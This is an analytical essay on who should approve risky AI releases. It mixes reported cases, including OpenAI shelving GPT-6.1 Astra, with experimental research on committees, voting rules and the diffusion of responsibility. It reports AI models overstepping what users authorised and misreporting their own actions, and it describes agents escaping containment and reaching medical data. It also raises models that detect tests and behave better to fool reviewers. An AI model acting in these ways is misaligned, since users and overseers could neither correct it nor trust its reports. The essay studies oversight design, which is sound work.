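The SSC's part is also unconfirmed, so it would be wrong to cite Astra as a model the committee is known to have cleared. *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a TechCrunch article reprinted by Ammon News, described the committee as having "the final say" on releases like Astra, but having that authority doesn't mean it reviewed or cleared this model. The SSC may have unanimously approved a release it didn't halt, or may only have been briefed on it. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced a new member and described the committee's responsibilities, but didn't mention a decision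 on Astra.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, previously declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential (Associated Press interview, carried by Fortune, 2025). Confidentiality probably helps members speak freely and protects sensitive security details. But it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the committee regularly demands changes or never has.

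The new member was Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The SSC's part in the Astra decision still cannot be judged by that standard.

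### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On 28 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the cancellation, the company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

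Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the reason was that the new model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One measured whether the model did only what users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully. The two failures make each other worse, because users can correct an agent that oversteps only if they find out.

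Jain also described a trade-off, in remarks Kobie quotes. A model should stay within its instructions but not give up whenever a task becomes difficult. If OpenAI trains it to stop and ask at every obstacle, it becomes safer but less useful. Somebody at OpenAI had to decide how much overstepping was too much, which again meant weighing misses against false alarms.

It isn't public who decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain explained the decision but didn't necessarily make it. Jain may have recommended against release and the chief executive accepted, or the chief executive may have reached that view first. SAG may also have recommended against release, or the SSC may have threatened to halt it. The model could also have failed a fixed test. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had introduced alignment evaluations that could block wider use of a model even inside the company. If GPT-6.1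 Astra failed a similar test for release, the people who had set the pass mark made much of the decision in advance.

The refusal also covered only one version of the model, which was narrower than some headlines suggested. OpenAI said it would keep the same base model and work on the failings in later versions.

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to hold the model back, but that the decision should not have been OpenAI's. A company gains from having the best model, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI behaves well, its rivals may not, and the ones that are behind have the most to gain from taking risks. Jackson also doubts that OpenAI has earned much trust, given its failures to contain its agents and its slowness in telling the Australian government that those agents had accessed medical data. He wants governments to assess models and decide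 whether companies can release them.

Jackson mostly rejects the suspicion that companies advertise danger to make their products seem powerful, since many people at these companies sincerely believe in the danger and investors seemed to be reacting badly to such news. The timing also counts against it, because OpenAI lost a major product the day before its annual developer conference.

His objection applies to both an accountable officer and an internal safety committee, because both depend on the company for their evidence and usually for their jobs. The SSC, as part of the nonprofit, is a partial answer, but it has no authority over Google or Anthropic. A government regulator could hold every company to the same standard, but it would still need much of its evidence from the companies, and enough expertise to notice when that evidence was weak. Jackson makes a good case that internal decisions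 are not enough, but even with a regulator, somebody inside each company would have to decide which models to submit and what to do with them in the meantime.

### How much so few cases can show

In September, OpenAI released one model and refused to release the next under the same published framework. The second model did worse on tests of honesty and scope, and by then Christiano had joined the SSC and OpenAI was under more public pressure over its agents. Any of these differences could explain the different outcome without any change in who had the authority to decide.

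A refusal by itself is weak evidence about who decided. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that OpenAI's chief executive simply follows SAG's advice or uses his own judgment. Suppose also that a model like GPT-6.1 Astra would be refused 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. (These numbers are invented.) After one refusal, the outsider should raise the probability that the chief executive simply follows SAG's advice from 50% to about 57%. Three independent refusals would raise it only to about 70%, and real decisions at one company are hardly independent.

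The known cases are also unrepresentative. Companies have reason to announce a refusal that makes them look responsible, and much less reason to announce that an executive overrode a committee. The India test became public about a year and a half after it happened, because a former employee spoke to a newspaper. It is not known whether there were other bypasses that nobody has described.

A single case can show that a particular failure is possible. Microsoft's test in India shows that a company can skip a committee whose approval it needs, and that directors may hear of it only by chance. The GPT-4o update shows that a company can let favourable numbers override testers' doubts when the testers have no power to block a launch. Neither case shows how often such failures happen, or whether a single accountable officer would have done better.

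The companies probably hold better evidence, such as the records OpenAI has promised to keep of SAG's advice. If OpenAI published SAG's recommendation for each model and whether the chief executive followed it, outsiders could at least count the overrides. The company could delay publication, perhaps by a year, and remove sensitive details.

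## Does responsibility get lost in a committee?

Outsiders can't name the person at OpenAI who accepted the residual risk of GPT-6 Astra. Critics of safety committees think committees make such gaps normal, because each member can shift responsibility to the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

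An AI release has the same structure. One team chooses the tests, another vouches for the filters, a committee votes and an executive signs. If the model then helps someone make a weapon, each of them can truthfully say that others contributed too.

Thompson thought individual officials could still fairly be blamed. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and willingly. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. Under his approach, a tester would be responsible for hiding a bad result, and a committee member for voting without reading the report. This makes more work for an investigator, who also needs good records.

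The second part of the argument against committees is that members may take less care because they share the decision, a problem that good records don't solve. Psychologists and economists have tested this effect in experiments. It is called diffusion of responsibility, and it means that each person feels less responsible when several people share a decision.

### Waiting for someone else to object

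Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. Each student then heard another participant, who was actually a recording, seem to have a seizure. The students couldn't find out how anyone else was responding. Among those who believed that only they could hear the victim, 85% went for help before the voice cut out, about two minutes in. That fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who believed four others were.

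Many of the students who stayed put had trembling hands when the experimenter came in, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to make up their minds. Students in the larger groups said the presence of others had made no difference to them. So a committee member who sincerely says "I would have done the same on my own" may be wrong.

The victim was more likely to get help than any one witness was to seek it. If five people each have a 31% chance of seeking help, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, which is almost the same as with a single witness. The larger group mainly delayed help. Darley and Latané calculated that a victim had about a 50% chance of getting help within 45 seconds with one witness, and no chance with five.

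How often a committee stops a dangerous release depends heavily on its voting rule. Suppose a sole officer would stop such a release 85% of the time, and each of five committee members would object 31% of the time. Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies. If one objection is enough to stop the release, the committee stops it about 84% of the time. If three are needed, it does so about 18% of the time. The calculation is crude because real members influence one another, but it shows that a committee of less vigilant people can be nearly as safe as one vigilant officer if any member can block a release.

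Later research found a smaller effect than the 1968 figures might suggest. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. The presence of others reduced helping by a modest third of a standard deviation or so. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations and when the bystanders weren't strangers.

An earlier experiment by Fischer, reported by the British Psychological Society, shows that greater danger can reduce the effect of other people's presence on whether someone helps. When a small man became violent towards a woman, 50% of people went to help if they were alone, but only 6% did if someone else was with them. When the man was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

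The fact that committee members know each other may offer only limited reassurance. Fischer and colleagues thought that familiar bystanders helped partly by offering physical support, which is of little use in a meeting. Committee members would also be looking at test scores, which are much less alarming than a violent attacker.

### When no single vote decides

A committee member may also think that objecting is pointless. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this with 252 participants, mostly undergraduates. Working alone, each could take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or refuse the money and let it live. Others decided in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Each member who agreed to the killing got €10, and one such choice was enough to kill all eight mice. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise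 all have died, which the participants learned only afterwards.)

The share of people who chose to kill mice for money was 46.0% among those deciding alone and 58.6% among those in groups, and every group lost all its mice. Group members chose at the same time, without knowing the others' choices, and those who thought their own choice unlikely to matter were much more willing to take the money.

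Falk and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let *c* be how bad someone would feel about causing the deaths, measured against the benefit of the money, and let *p* be the probability that their choice decides the outcome. A person who cares only about consequences takes the money if *p* × *c* is no more than 1. Someone with a *c* of 5 refuses when deciding alone, because *p* is then 1, but takes the money in a group where *p* is 10%.

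The model also applies to a committee vote. In a committee of five that decides by simple majority, the fifth member's vote matters only if the other four split 2 to 2. If each of those four has an 80% chance of voting for release, that happens about 15% of the time. A member who would refuse release as sole officer might well go along with the majority, despite holding the same view of the danger.

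Some people don't reason this way. Of the participants who were certain that their choice couldn't save the mice, 17.9% still refused the money. A company would probably want someone like that on its safety committee, but under majority rule the others can outvote them.

Falk and colleagues found a similar gap when they replaced the mice with a donation to a children's cancer charity. When deciding alone, 39.7% of people kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups. When the same people chose a second time, selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly at all among people deciding alone. That is a bad sign for a standing committee, whose members have many chances to learn that their votes rarely decide anything. In a version where people chose in turn, almost everyone kept the money once someone before them had.

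### When either person could have refused

An experiment on shared control suggests that giving every committee member a veto may not be enough to stop responsibility from getting lost. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, asked people to choose between an even division of money and one that favoured themselves. When people decided alone, 74% chose the even division, according to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a later discussion of the experiment. In another version, two people decided together, and the unfair division took effect only if both chose it. Either could have guaranteed a fair result, yet selfish choices were more common than among people deciding alone.

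*Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains this by the fear of condemnation, since nobody can single out either person if both must agree to something shabby. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

Anthropic's dual approval has the same structure. Each of its two officers might sign something they would have refused to sign alone. But both are publicly known and have a formal duty, which should make it much harder for either to use the other's signature as an excuse.

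### Passing the decision on

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) looked at how other people assign blame. Students in Zurich were put into groups of four, and each group got 20 points, worth money. The points could be split equally, or the first two players could get 9 each and the other two 1 each. The first player could choose the split or hand the decision to the second player. One of the two players who stood to lose could then pay a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

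First players who chose the unfair division themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the second player chose the unfair division, they lost 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. First players seem to have anticipated this, because 56% delegated when punishment was possible and 17% did when it wasn't. The pattern of punishment stayed the same over ten rounds in a repeated version.

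Delegation shifted blame between the two players but didn't remove it. Together they lost about 5.0 points when the first player made the unfair choice and about 5.3 when the second did. Everyone in the experiment could see who had decided, which outsiders usually can't see at an AI company. In another version, some first players could delegate only to a die. They lost 2.98 points when the die produced the unfair division, so even leaving the choice to chance spared them part of the blame.

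Either design could let a chief executive shift blame for an unpopular decision. The executive could hand the decision to a committee or, just as easily, to a single safety officer, as OpenAI's rules allow. The officer would then take most of the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest, without testing it, that companies sometimes hire consultants to deflect blame. An advisory committee could serve the same purpose for an executive who had already decided.

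### From students to experts

None of these experiments involved experts weighing technical evidence, and none compared a committee with an accountable officer. The participants mostly couldn't talk to each other before choosing, and Falk and colleagues paid people in sealed envelopes so that nobody would know what anyone had earned. Members of a safety committee discuss their decision, know one another and have professional reputations to lose, which should weaken the effect.

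Other differences between the experiments and a safety committee could strengthen the diffusion of responsibility. Committee members may have far more than €10 at stake in a release. In most of the experiments the harm was certain once someone chose it, whereas a member looking at ambiguous test results can easily believe there is no harm to prevent. Members might then all skim a report because they assume somebody else has read it closely.

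Members might also leave everything to the best-qualified person in the room. Darley and Latané offer only slight evidence against this, from five participants who believed that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward. All five went for help anyway.

The experiments make it likely that sharing a decision weakens some people's sense of responsibility. No one knows how large the effect is among experts whose names are recorded in the minutes.

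### A named owner for every decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every consequential decision at an AI company have an identifiable owner. The owner must be a person with defined authority, whom others can later ask why they made the decision. A committee doesn't qualify, and neither does a job title, presumably because the holder may have changed by the time anyone asks.

They also want the company to record, before it acts, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse course. If the owner overrode a warning, the record would give the owner's name.

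In the invented company described earlier, the record might show that the head of biosecurity objected because outside testers had got around the filter, and that the chief risk officer released the model anyway, and why. The public would see a summary with the owner's name and whether anyone had challenged the decision. Only an independent supervisor would see the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object without retaliation.

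Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named owner so that decisions don't disappear into "the diffused responsibility of some committees", but they don't want one person to carry the failure of a whole institution. They accept that a complex failure won't always trace back to one person or one decision. Reviewers should therefore check whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and didn't retaliate against the critic. An owner who did all this has a defence even if the model later causes harm.

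They aren't entirely consistent about committees. One of their questions asks companies which "named person or body" owned a decision to deploy despite a serious warning, but their standard for an acceptable answer rules out a committee. Their evidence is mostly analogy to surgeons, pilots and auditors, who sign for their work, but whether signing improves decisions is an empirical question.

A company can also lose track of responsibility without giving the decision to a committee. OpenAI has a sole decider on paper but has not publicly named who was responsible for the Astra decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues give another example, an AI agent that keeps following its instructions long after the person who set it up has moved on. They want each agent to have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

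### Signed votes

A committee can also show how each member voted. On many appeal courts, several judges decide by majority, and each signs or joins an opinion, so anyone can see who dissented and why. A safety committee could record each member's vote with a paragraph of reasons. This would take little effort and go well beyond OpenAI's published rules.

Signed votes would remove the anonymity that may have made selfish choices easier in the experiments. But after a 4 to 1 vote for release, each member of the majority could still use the excuse that their own vote made no difference.

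If release needs three votes and four committee members vote for it, each of the four can say that it would have gone ahead without their vote. Legal theorists answer this excuse by counting an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of acts that together were enough for the result. Any three of the four votes were enough for release, and each vote was necessary to every set of three that included it. So all four members helped to cause the release, although none of them could have prevented it alone. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) likewise argues that philosophers have been too quick to find gaps in individual responsibility when people act together.

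### Can the committee itself be responsible?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can itself be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the evidence, and controls what it does. A safety committee with the power to decide could meet all three conditions. They base their argument partly on the discursive dilemma, a puzzle in which a group's judgement can differ from those of its members.

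Suppose a committee of three must block a model if its capability is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. Both conditions have to hold. The members disagree as follows:

| | Is the capability dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Block the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Member B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Member C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

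Each member's views are consistent with the rule, but the majority views taken together are not. If the committee votes directly on the release, it releases the model even though a majority considers the capability dangerous and a majority considers the safeguards inadequate. If it votes on those two questions and applies the rule, it blocks a model that two of its three members would release. Whoever chooses the procedure, perhaps the chair, can therefore determine the outcome.

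Responsibility is still fairly easy to trace if the committee votes on the release and the model causes harm. If one member trusted inadequate safeguards and another dismissed a dangerous capability, their signed votes would show it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when there are three areas of risk, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and an unacceptable risk in any one is enough to block the model. Suppose each of three committee members finds the risk unacceptable in a different area and acceptable in the other two. If the committee votes area by area, the model passes each vote 2 to 1 and is released, although all three members think it should be blocked. Pettit has called this kind of case a "problem of no hands", in which the group is responsible for the outcome but no member is.

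That seems too generous to the members. Any of them could have noticed the contradiction and asked for a vote on the release itself. A sensible committee would take both kinds of vote and hold the model back until it had resolved any conflict between them. A sole officer is less prone to the problem because there is only one set of judgements to reconcile. But the officer could recreate it by accepting the verdicts of three separate panels without checking whether they are consistent.

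Holding the group responsible is useful in practice because a regulator can fine a company without first working out which employee was at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* raises the usual objection that members who didn't cause the harm may suffer unjustly for it. If the committee lost its bonus over the release in the table, member A would be penalized for a decision they had voted against.

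A shared penalty may also do little to change how people vote. A member who thinks their vote has a 15% chance of deciding the matter has reason to count only 15% of the penalty, because otherwise their vote won't affect whether the group is penalized. If the penalty instead falls only on those who voted for release, each member can avoid all of it by voting no.

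## Does a committee judge danger better than one person?

Sharing a decision may make people less careful, but a committee has more people who might notice a problem. Whether it judges danger better than a single officer depends mainly on its voting rule and on how often its members make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for groups, his jury theorem, in 1785. It applies to a group choosing by majority vote between two answers, only one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two conditions in modern terms. Every member must have the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors must be independent, so that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If both conditions hold, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group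 (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of error shrinks towards zero.

Five people who judge independently and are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. With 101 of them, the figure is about 98%. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further.

Unequal ability can also make a committee less accurate than its best member. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with four colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. This is a concern for a body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which draws its members from leadership across the company.

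Condorcet's theorem also requires the question to have a correct answer. Whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon is a question of fact, but how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is mostly a question of values. The five executives in the invented company described earlier disagreed only about that, and the theorem gives no reason to trust three of them over one on that point.

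### Five reviewers against one officer

Suppose each reviewer flags a dangerous model with probability 0.8 and a safe one with probability 0.1. An officer working alone then misses 20% of dangerous models and blocks 10% of safe ones. Five independent reviewers do better or much worse, depending on how many of them it takes to block a release:

| Reviewers needed to block | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked |
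|---|---|---|
| **One officer, alone** | 20% | 10% |
| **Any one of five** | 0.03% | 41% |
| **Any two of five** | 0.7% | 8% |
| **Any three of five (majority)** | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| **All five** | 67% | 0.001% |

If five reviewers each have an independent 0.8 chance of flagging a dangerous model, a committee that decides by majority misses it when two or fewer of them flag it. The probability of a miss is 0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³, or about 0.058.

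A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than the officer does, and so does a rule that lets any two reviewers block a release. The last rule, under which a release goes ahead unless everyone agrees to stop it, is very dangerous because one reviewer who wrongly judges a model safe is enough to let it through. A committee could adopt this rule without meaning to.

The figures are based on the assumption that reviewers are as vigilant in a group as they would be alone, which the experiments on shared responsibility give some reason to doubt. They are also based on a more important assumption, that reviewers judge independently of one another.

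### When everyone reads the same report

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated". A secret ballot doesn't restore independence, because members who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if they have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same overheated room.

Suppose the five reviewers judge independently half the time, and the other half they all follow one signal that is as reliable as a single reviewer. The majority misses 5.8% of dangerous models when the reviewers judge independently and 20%, the same as the officer, when they follow the signal. On average it misses 12.9%, more than twice the rate if they always judged independently. Under the rule that lets any one reviewer block, misses rise even more, from 0.03% to 10%, because having five vetoes helps little when the same error has misled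 all five reviewers.

A committee like SAG is in roughly this position because it relies on internal test reports. A careful member may spot bad reasoning in them, but if the testers overlooked a capability, nobody on the committee will find it by reading more closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that "the group cannot beat the facts", meaning that however large the committee is, a majority can be right only about as often as the shared evidence supports the right conclusion.

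A unanimous vote is also weaker evidence of safety when reviewers rely on the same information. Five fully independent reviewers are 1,845 times as likely to unanimously approve a safe model as a dangerous one. If they follow a common signal half the time, the ratio falls to about 7, compared with 4.5 for a single reviewer. In that case, an executive who initially sees a 3% chance that the model is too dangerous should lower that estimate to about 0.4% after five approvals, compared with 0.7% after one.

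A unanimous vote can be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses courts whose judges may have been captured, meaning that an outside influence controls their votes. It uses the example of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court whose rule was to acquit a defendant if every judge voted to convict. A unanimous vote looks almost the same whether it comes from an honest court facing overwhelming evidence or from a captured court, whereas a dissent suggests that at least one judge was free to disagree. If the chief executive appoints a safety committee's members, as at OpenAI, a long run of unanimous approvals should therefore reassure the board less than the same run with a few dissents, although it would be absurd to block every model that the committee unanimously approves.

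People are more likely to reach independent judgments if they gather separate evidence than if they all read the same evidence. Doctors who each run their own test on a patient add information that they couldn't get by all interpreting one result. Even separate tests can fail together, for instance if something in the patient's body distorts all of them. Similarly, an AI model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves better could mislead an outside laboratory as easily as the company's own staff. Still, a company would probably learn more from a second testing team with different methods than from two more people reading the first team's report.

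### How many approvals should a release need?

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how much agreement an organisation should require before it accepts a project. Each member votes to approve or reject the project, and the best number of approvals to require depends on how reliable the members are and what is at stake.

Let *p* now be the probability that a model is too dangerous before the committee reviews it, *M* the loss from a miss, and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Sah and Stiglitz combine these into β = *pM* / ((1 − *p*)*F*), which is the expected loss from releasing every model divided by the expected loss from blocking every one.

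The number of approvals a release should need depends on β. In the example, an approval is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, and an objection is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 times as likely. With *k* approvals out of five, the company should release the model if 4.5ᵏ × 0.125⁵⁻ᵏ is at least β. The product is about 0.04 for two approvals, 1.4 for three, 51 for four and 1,845 for five. A simple majority is therefore the best rule if β is between 0.04 and 1.4. A release should need four approvals if β is between 1.4 and 51, and all five if it is between 51 and 1,845.

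Everyone in the invented company put the danger at 3%. If that was their estimate before the committee's review, the executives who thought a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm have a β of about 3.1 and should want a four-vote rule. Those who thought it was 19 times as bad have a β of about 0.6 and should be content with a majority. Because the executives disagree about how bad a miss is, they also disagree about the voting rule, so whoever writes the committee's rules settles part of that disagreement before the committee reviews any model.

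Giving every member a veto could be right for the worst dangers, even though it blocks 41% of safe models. If 3% of models are dangerous, it is the best rule once a miss is about 1,660 times as bad as a false alarm. If blocking a safe model costs $150 million, a miss would have to cost about $250 billion, which is within the range OpenAI uses to define severe harm. The result is sensitive to the guessed inputs and to the assumption that the reviewers are independent.

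Sah and Stiglitz also compare committees with hierarchies, in which each level reviews only what the level below has approved, and a project needs every level's approval. A five-level hierarchy makes the same errors as a five-member committee in which any member can block, but with less work. With the numbers above, a dangerous model gets 1.25 reviews on average and a safe one gets 4.1, whereas the committee always does five. The hierarchy is slower, though, because its reviews happen one after another. An AI company whose testers, safety group and chief executive can each stop a model is a hierarchy. OpenAI has one level fewer, because SAG only advises.

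A polyarchy is the reverse, an organisation that accepts a project as soon as any one unit approves it. The AI industry as a whole resembles a polyarchy, although no company would choose this structure for its own decisions about dangerous models. If five developers each have an equally dangerous model, and each independently has a 20% chance of missing the danger, there is a 67% chance that at least one releases its model. Better committees at four of the companies wouldn't reduce the risk much if the fifth were careless.

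### Voting against one's own evidence

So far each reviewer has voted according to what they saw. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who vote strategically when a conviction requires a unanimous vote. In this model, juries can frequently convict the innocent and acquit the guilty, and a larger jury may convict more innocent people, even though requiring unanimity seems to protect them.

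The AI equivalent is a release that needs every member's approval. One of five reviewers might find evidence that raises the probability of danger from 3% to about 20%. The reviewer reasons that an objection changes the outcome only if the other four approve, and that if four competent colleagues have all found the model safe, it probably is. With the numbers above, the probability of danger then falls to 0.06%, well below the 1% at which even the most cautious executives would block the release. So the reviewer approves it despite the evidence they found.

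This reasoning assumes that the other four reviewers voted sincerely. If everyone reasoned this way, that assumption would be false and the votes would carry no information. Feddersen and Pesendorfer therefore look for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour. In this example, where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, reviewers who see danger would approve anyway about 27% of the time. The miss rate would rise from 0.03% under sincere voting to 1.3%. With ten reviewers instead of five, it would be 1.9%.

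Strategic voting also cuts false alarms from 41% to 32%. The expected loss falls slightly because a veto for everyone was too strict a rule for these stakes. But a company that gave everyone a veto to make misses almost impossible wouldn't achieve that.

Real people do vote strategically, though less than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups of three or six vote on a problem like a jury's. Under a unanimity rule, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own evidence pointed to innocence. But the groups still convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory's prediction. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, a later experiment with larger juries, describes itself as one of the studies that find strategic voting, but generally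 less of it than Feddersen and Pesendorfer expected.

This makes the strategic problem a weak argument against vetoes. Members of a safety committee can also discuss their evidence before they vote, and many people dislike voting for something they don't believe. Signed votes with written reasons would probably strengthen that dislike, since reviewers would have to explain why they approved a model they had flagged in their own analysis.

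### Central banking in the laboratory

Committees set interest rates in most countries, and economists have tested whether they should. Alan Blinder came away from his time as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve thinking that committees were slow to act. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, ran two experiments in which Princeton students made the same decisions alone and in groups of five.

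In one guessing game, a computerised urn held equal numbers of red and blue balls until, at a random moment, one colour rose to 70%. Players drew balls and guessed which colour had increased. They earned 60 points for a correct guess and lost one point for every draw they waited after the change. Individuals guessed wrong 15.7% of the time and groups 10.7%.

That gain is much smaller than Condorcet's theorem would suggest. Five independent people who each err 15.7% of the time would produce a wrong majority only 3% of the time. The gain was probably smaller because the whole group watched the same draws, so an unlucky run of red balls misled everyone together. Some of the gain came from practice. When Blinder and Morgan left out the first ten rounds played under each arrangement, the accuracy gap shrank from 5.0 percentage points to 2.9.

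In the other game, players raised or lowered interest rates to manage a simulated economy. A hidden shock hit the economy, and players had to detect it through random noise. Individuals made their first move in the wrong direction 15.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for groups. Groups averaged 88.3 points out of 100, and individuals averaged 85.3.

Blinder and Morgan were surprised to find that groups didn't need significantly more information than individuals before deciding. In the guessing game, groups waited an average of 6.6 draws after the change, and individuals waited 6.4. In the simulated economy, groups waited 2.3 quarters and individuals 2.45. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experimenters didn't record how many minutes the decisions took, but they were quite certain that groups took longer. For an ordinary release, the number of tests a committee waits for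 matters more than the time taken by an extra meeting, but an emergency halt has to be decided quickly, and the experiments give no reason to think a committee would be as fast as one person.

Majority and unanimity rules gave almost identical results, because once three or four students agreed, the others usually joined them immediately. It is hard to tell whether they were persuaded or were just being polite.

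Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran a similar game at the London School of Economics with 170 students in 34 committees. Each member entered a preferred interest rate, and the computer applied the median. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41. Part of the difference came from avoiding very bad decisions. Some individuals scored far below zero, which almost never happened to a committee, because one member's wild choice can't move the median much. When a bad decision could be catastrophic, this protection may matter more than the higher average.

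The rest of the gain came from members learning from one another, and they didn't need to talk to do so. Committees that discussed their decisions averaged 67 and those that saw only each other's votes averaged 69, a difference that could easily be chance. Lombardelli and colleagues suspect that discussion helps more with real policy, which is harder to learn by watching than a game is. A review of a model's safeguards is surely closer to real policy in this respect, since a member's vote doesn't show which flaw they found.

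A company choosing an officer would look for its best judge, so the fairest comparison is with the best member of each committee. The committees scored only slightly higher than the person with the best average across all the individual rounds (68 against 65). Judged by the final rounds alone, when everyone had practised, they beat every member except the best. Lombardelli and colleagues still favour committees because it is hard to know in advance who the best person will be. Blinder and Morgan had the same trouble, finding no reliable differences in skill between players of the guessing game.

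*Leadership in Groups*, a follow-up by Blinder and Morgan, found that groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one, and that groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four. If that carries over to safety committees, a company gains little by making them large, and they don't need a strong chair to be accurate, although there may be other reasons to have one.

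### When discussion pushes a group further

Discussion can make a group more extreme than the average of its members' views, an effect known as group polarisation. Lombardelli and colleagues summarise psychological experiments by Stoner in 1961 and Myers in 1982 that showed this effect. The majority side comes up with more arguments for its position. Members also want to compare well with their peers, so they may take a stronger line in the direction the group already favours. Stoner called the result a "risky shift", but the same process should make a cautious group more cautious.

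A safety committee's decision therefore depends heavily on which way its members lean before they meet. Suppose four of five lean towards release. They will probably think of more reasons to release the model than the fifth can think of to block it, even if all their reasons come from one favourable test. A member who hears four arguments may count them as four pieces of evidence and end up more confident than anyone was at the start. At a company with a launch date and a rival close behind, the committee probably starts out leaning towards release more often than not.

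Polarisation doesn't make groups worse judges overall. Lombardelli and colleagues conclude from the research that a group should do at least as well as its average member, provided it doesn't agree too easily or too quickly. They cite Hall's 1971 experiments, in which the groups that did best at complex tasks were often those that agreed least early on. Early disagreement helps only if people voice it, and social pressure can stop them.

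### Judges who seldom learn that they were wrong

Participants in all the experiments had the advantage of feedback on their decisions. Players in the London game saw their score after every decision, and the average individual score rose from 23 in the first round to 53 in the last. People who review AI models for catastrophic risks get hardly any feedback of this kind.

Suppose a company reviews six releases a year and 3% of them are too dangerous. An officer who misses a fifth of the dangerous ones will let one through about every 28 years. A committee of five independent reviewers with the same miss rate, deciding by majority, will let one through about every 96 years. These mistakes are too rare for the company or an outsider to tell from the record whether the officer or the committee was the better judge.

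Whoever decides whether to release a model gets little feedback on whether they judged its danger correctly. If the company blocks a safe model, nobody finds out that it was safe. If it releases a dangerous one, the harm may come years later, or never if nobody tries to misuse it. A long record without disasters could therefore reflect either good judgement or luck. This makes it hard to choose a sole officer on merit, because a candidate's record doesn't show how well they judge rare disasters.

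This uncertainty about ability matters for the choice of voting rule. A reviewer may be right about most models and still be worse than chance at recognising one kind, such as a model that behaves well because it has detected the test. Suppose each reviewer flags such a model only 30% of the time, independently of the others. A sole officer then misses 70% of these models, and a majority vote of five reviewers misses 84%, because the majority can outvote one or two people who notice the danger. If any one of the five can block, the committee misses 17%. Majority voting is therefore a poor defence against dangers that most experts would overlook, which are arguably the ones a safety committee exists to catch.

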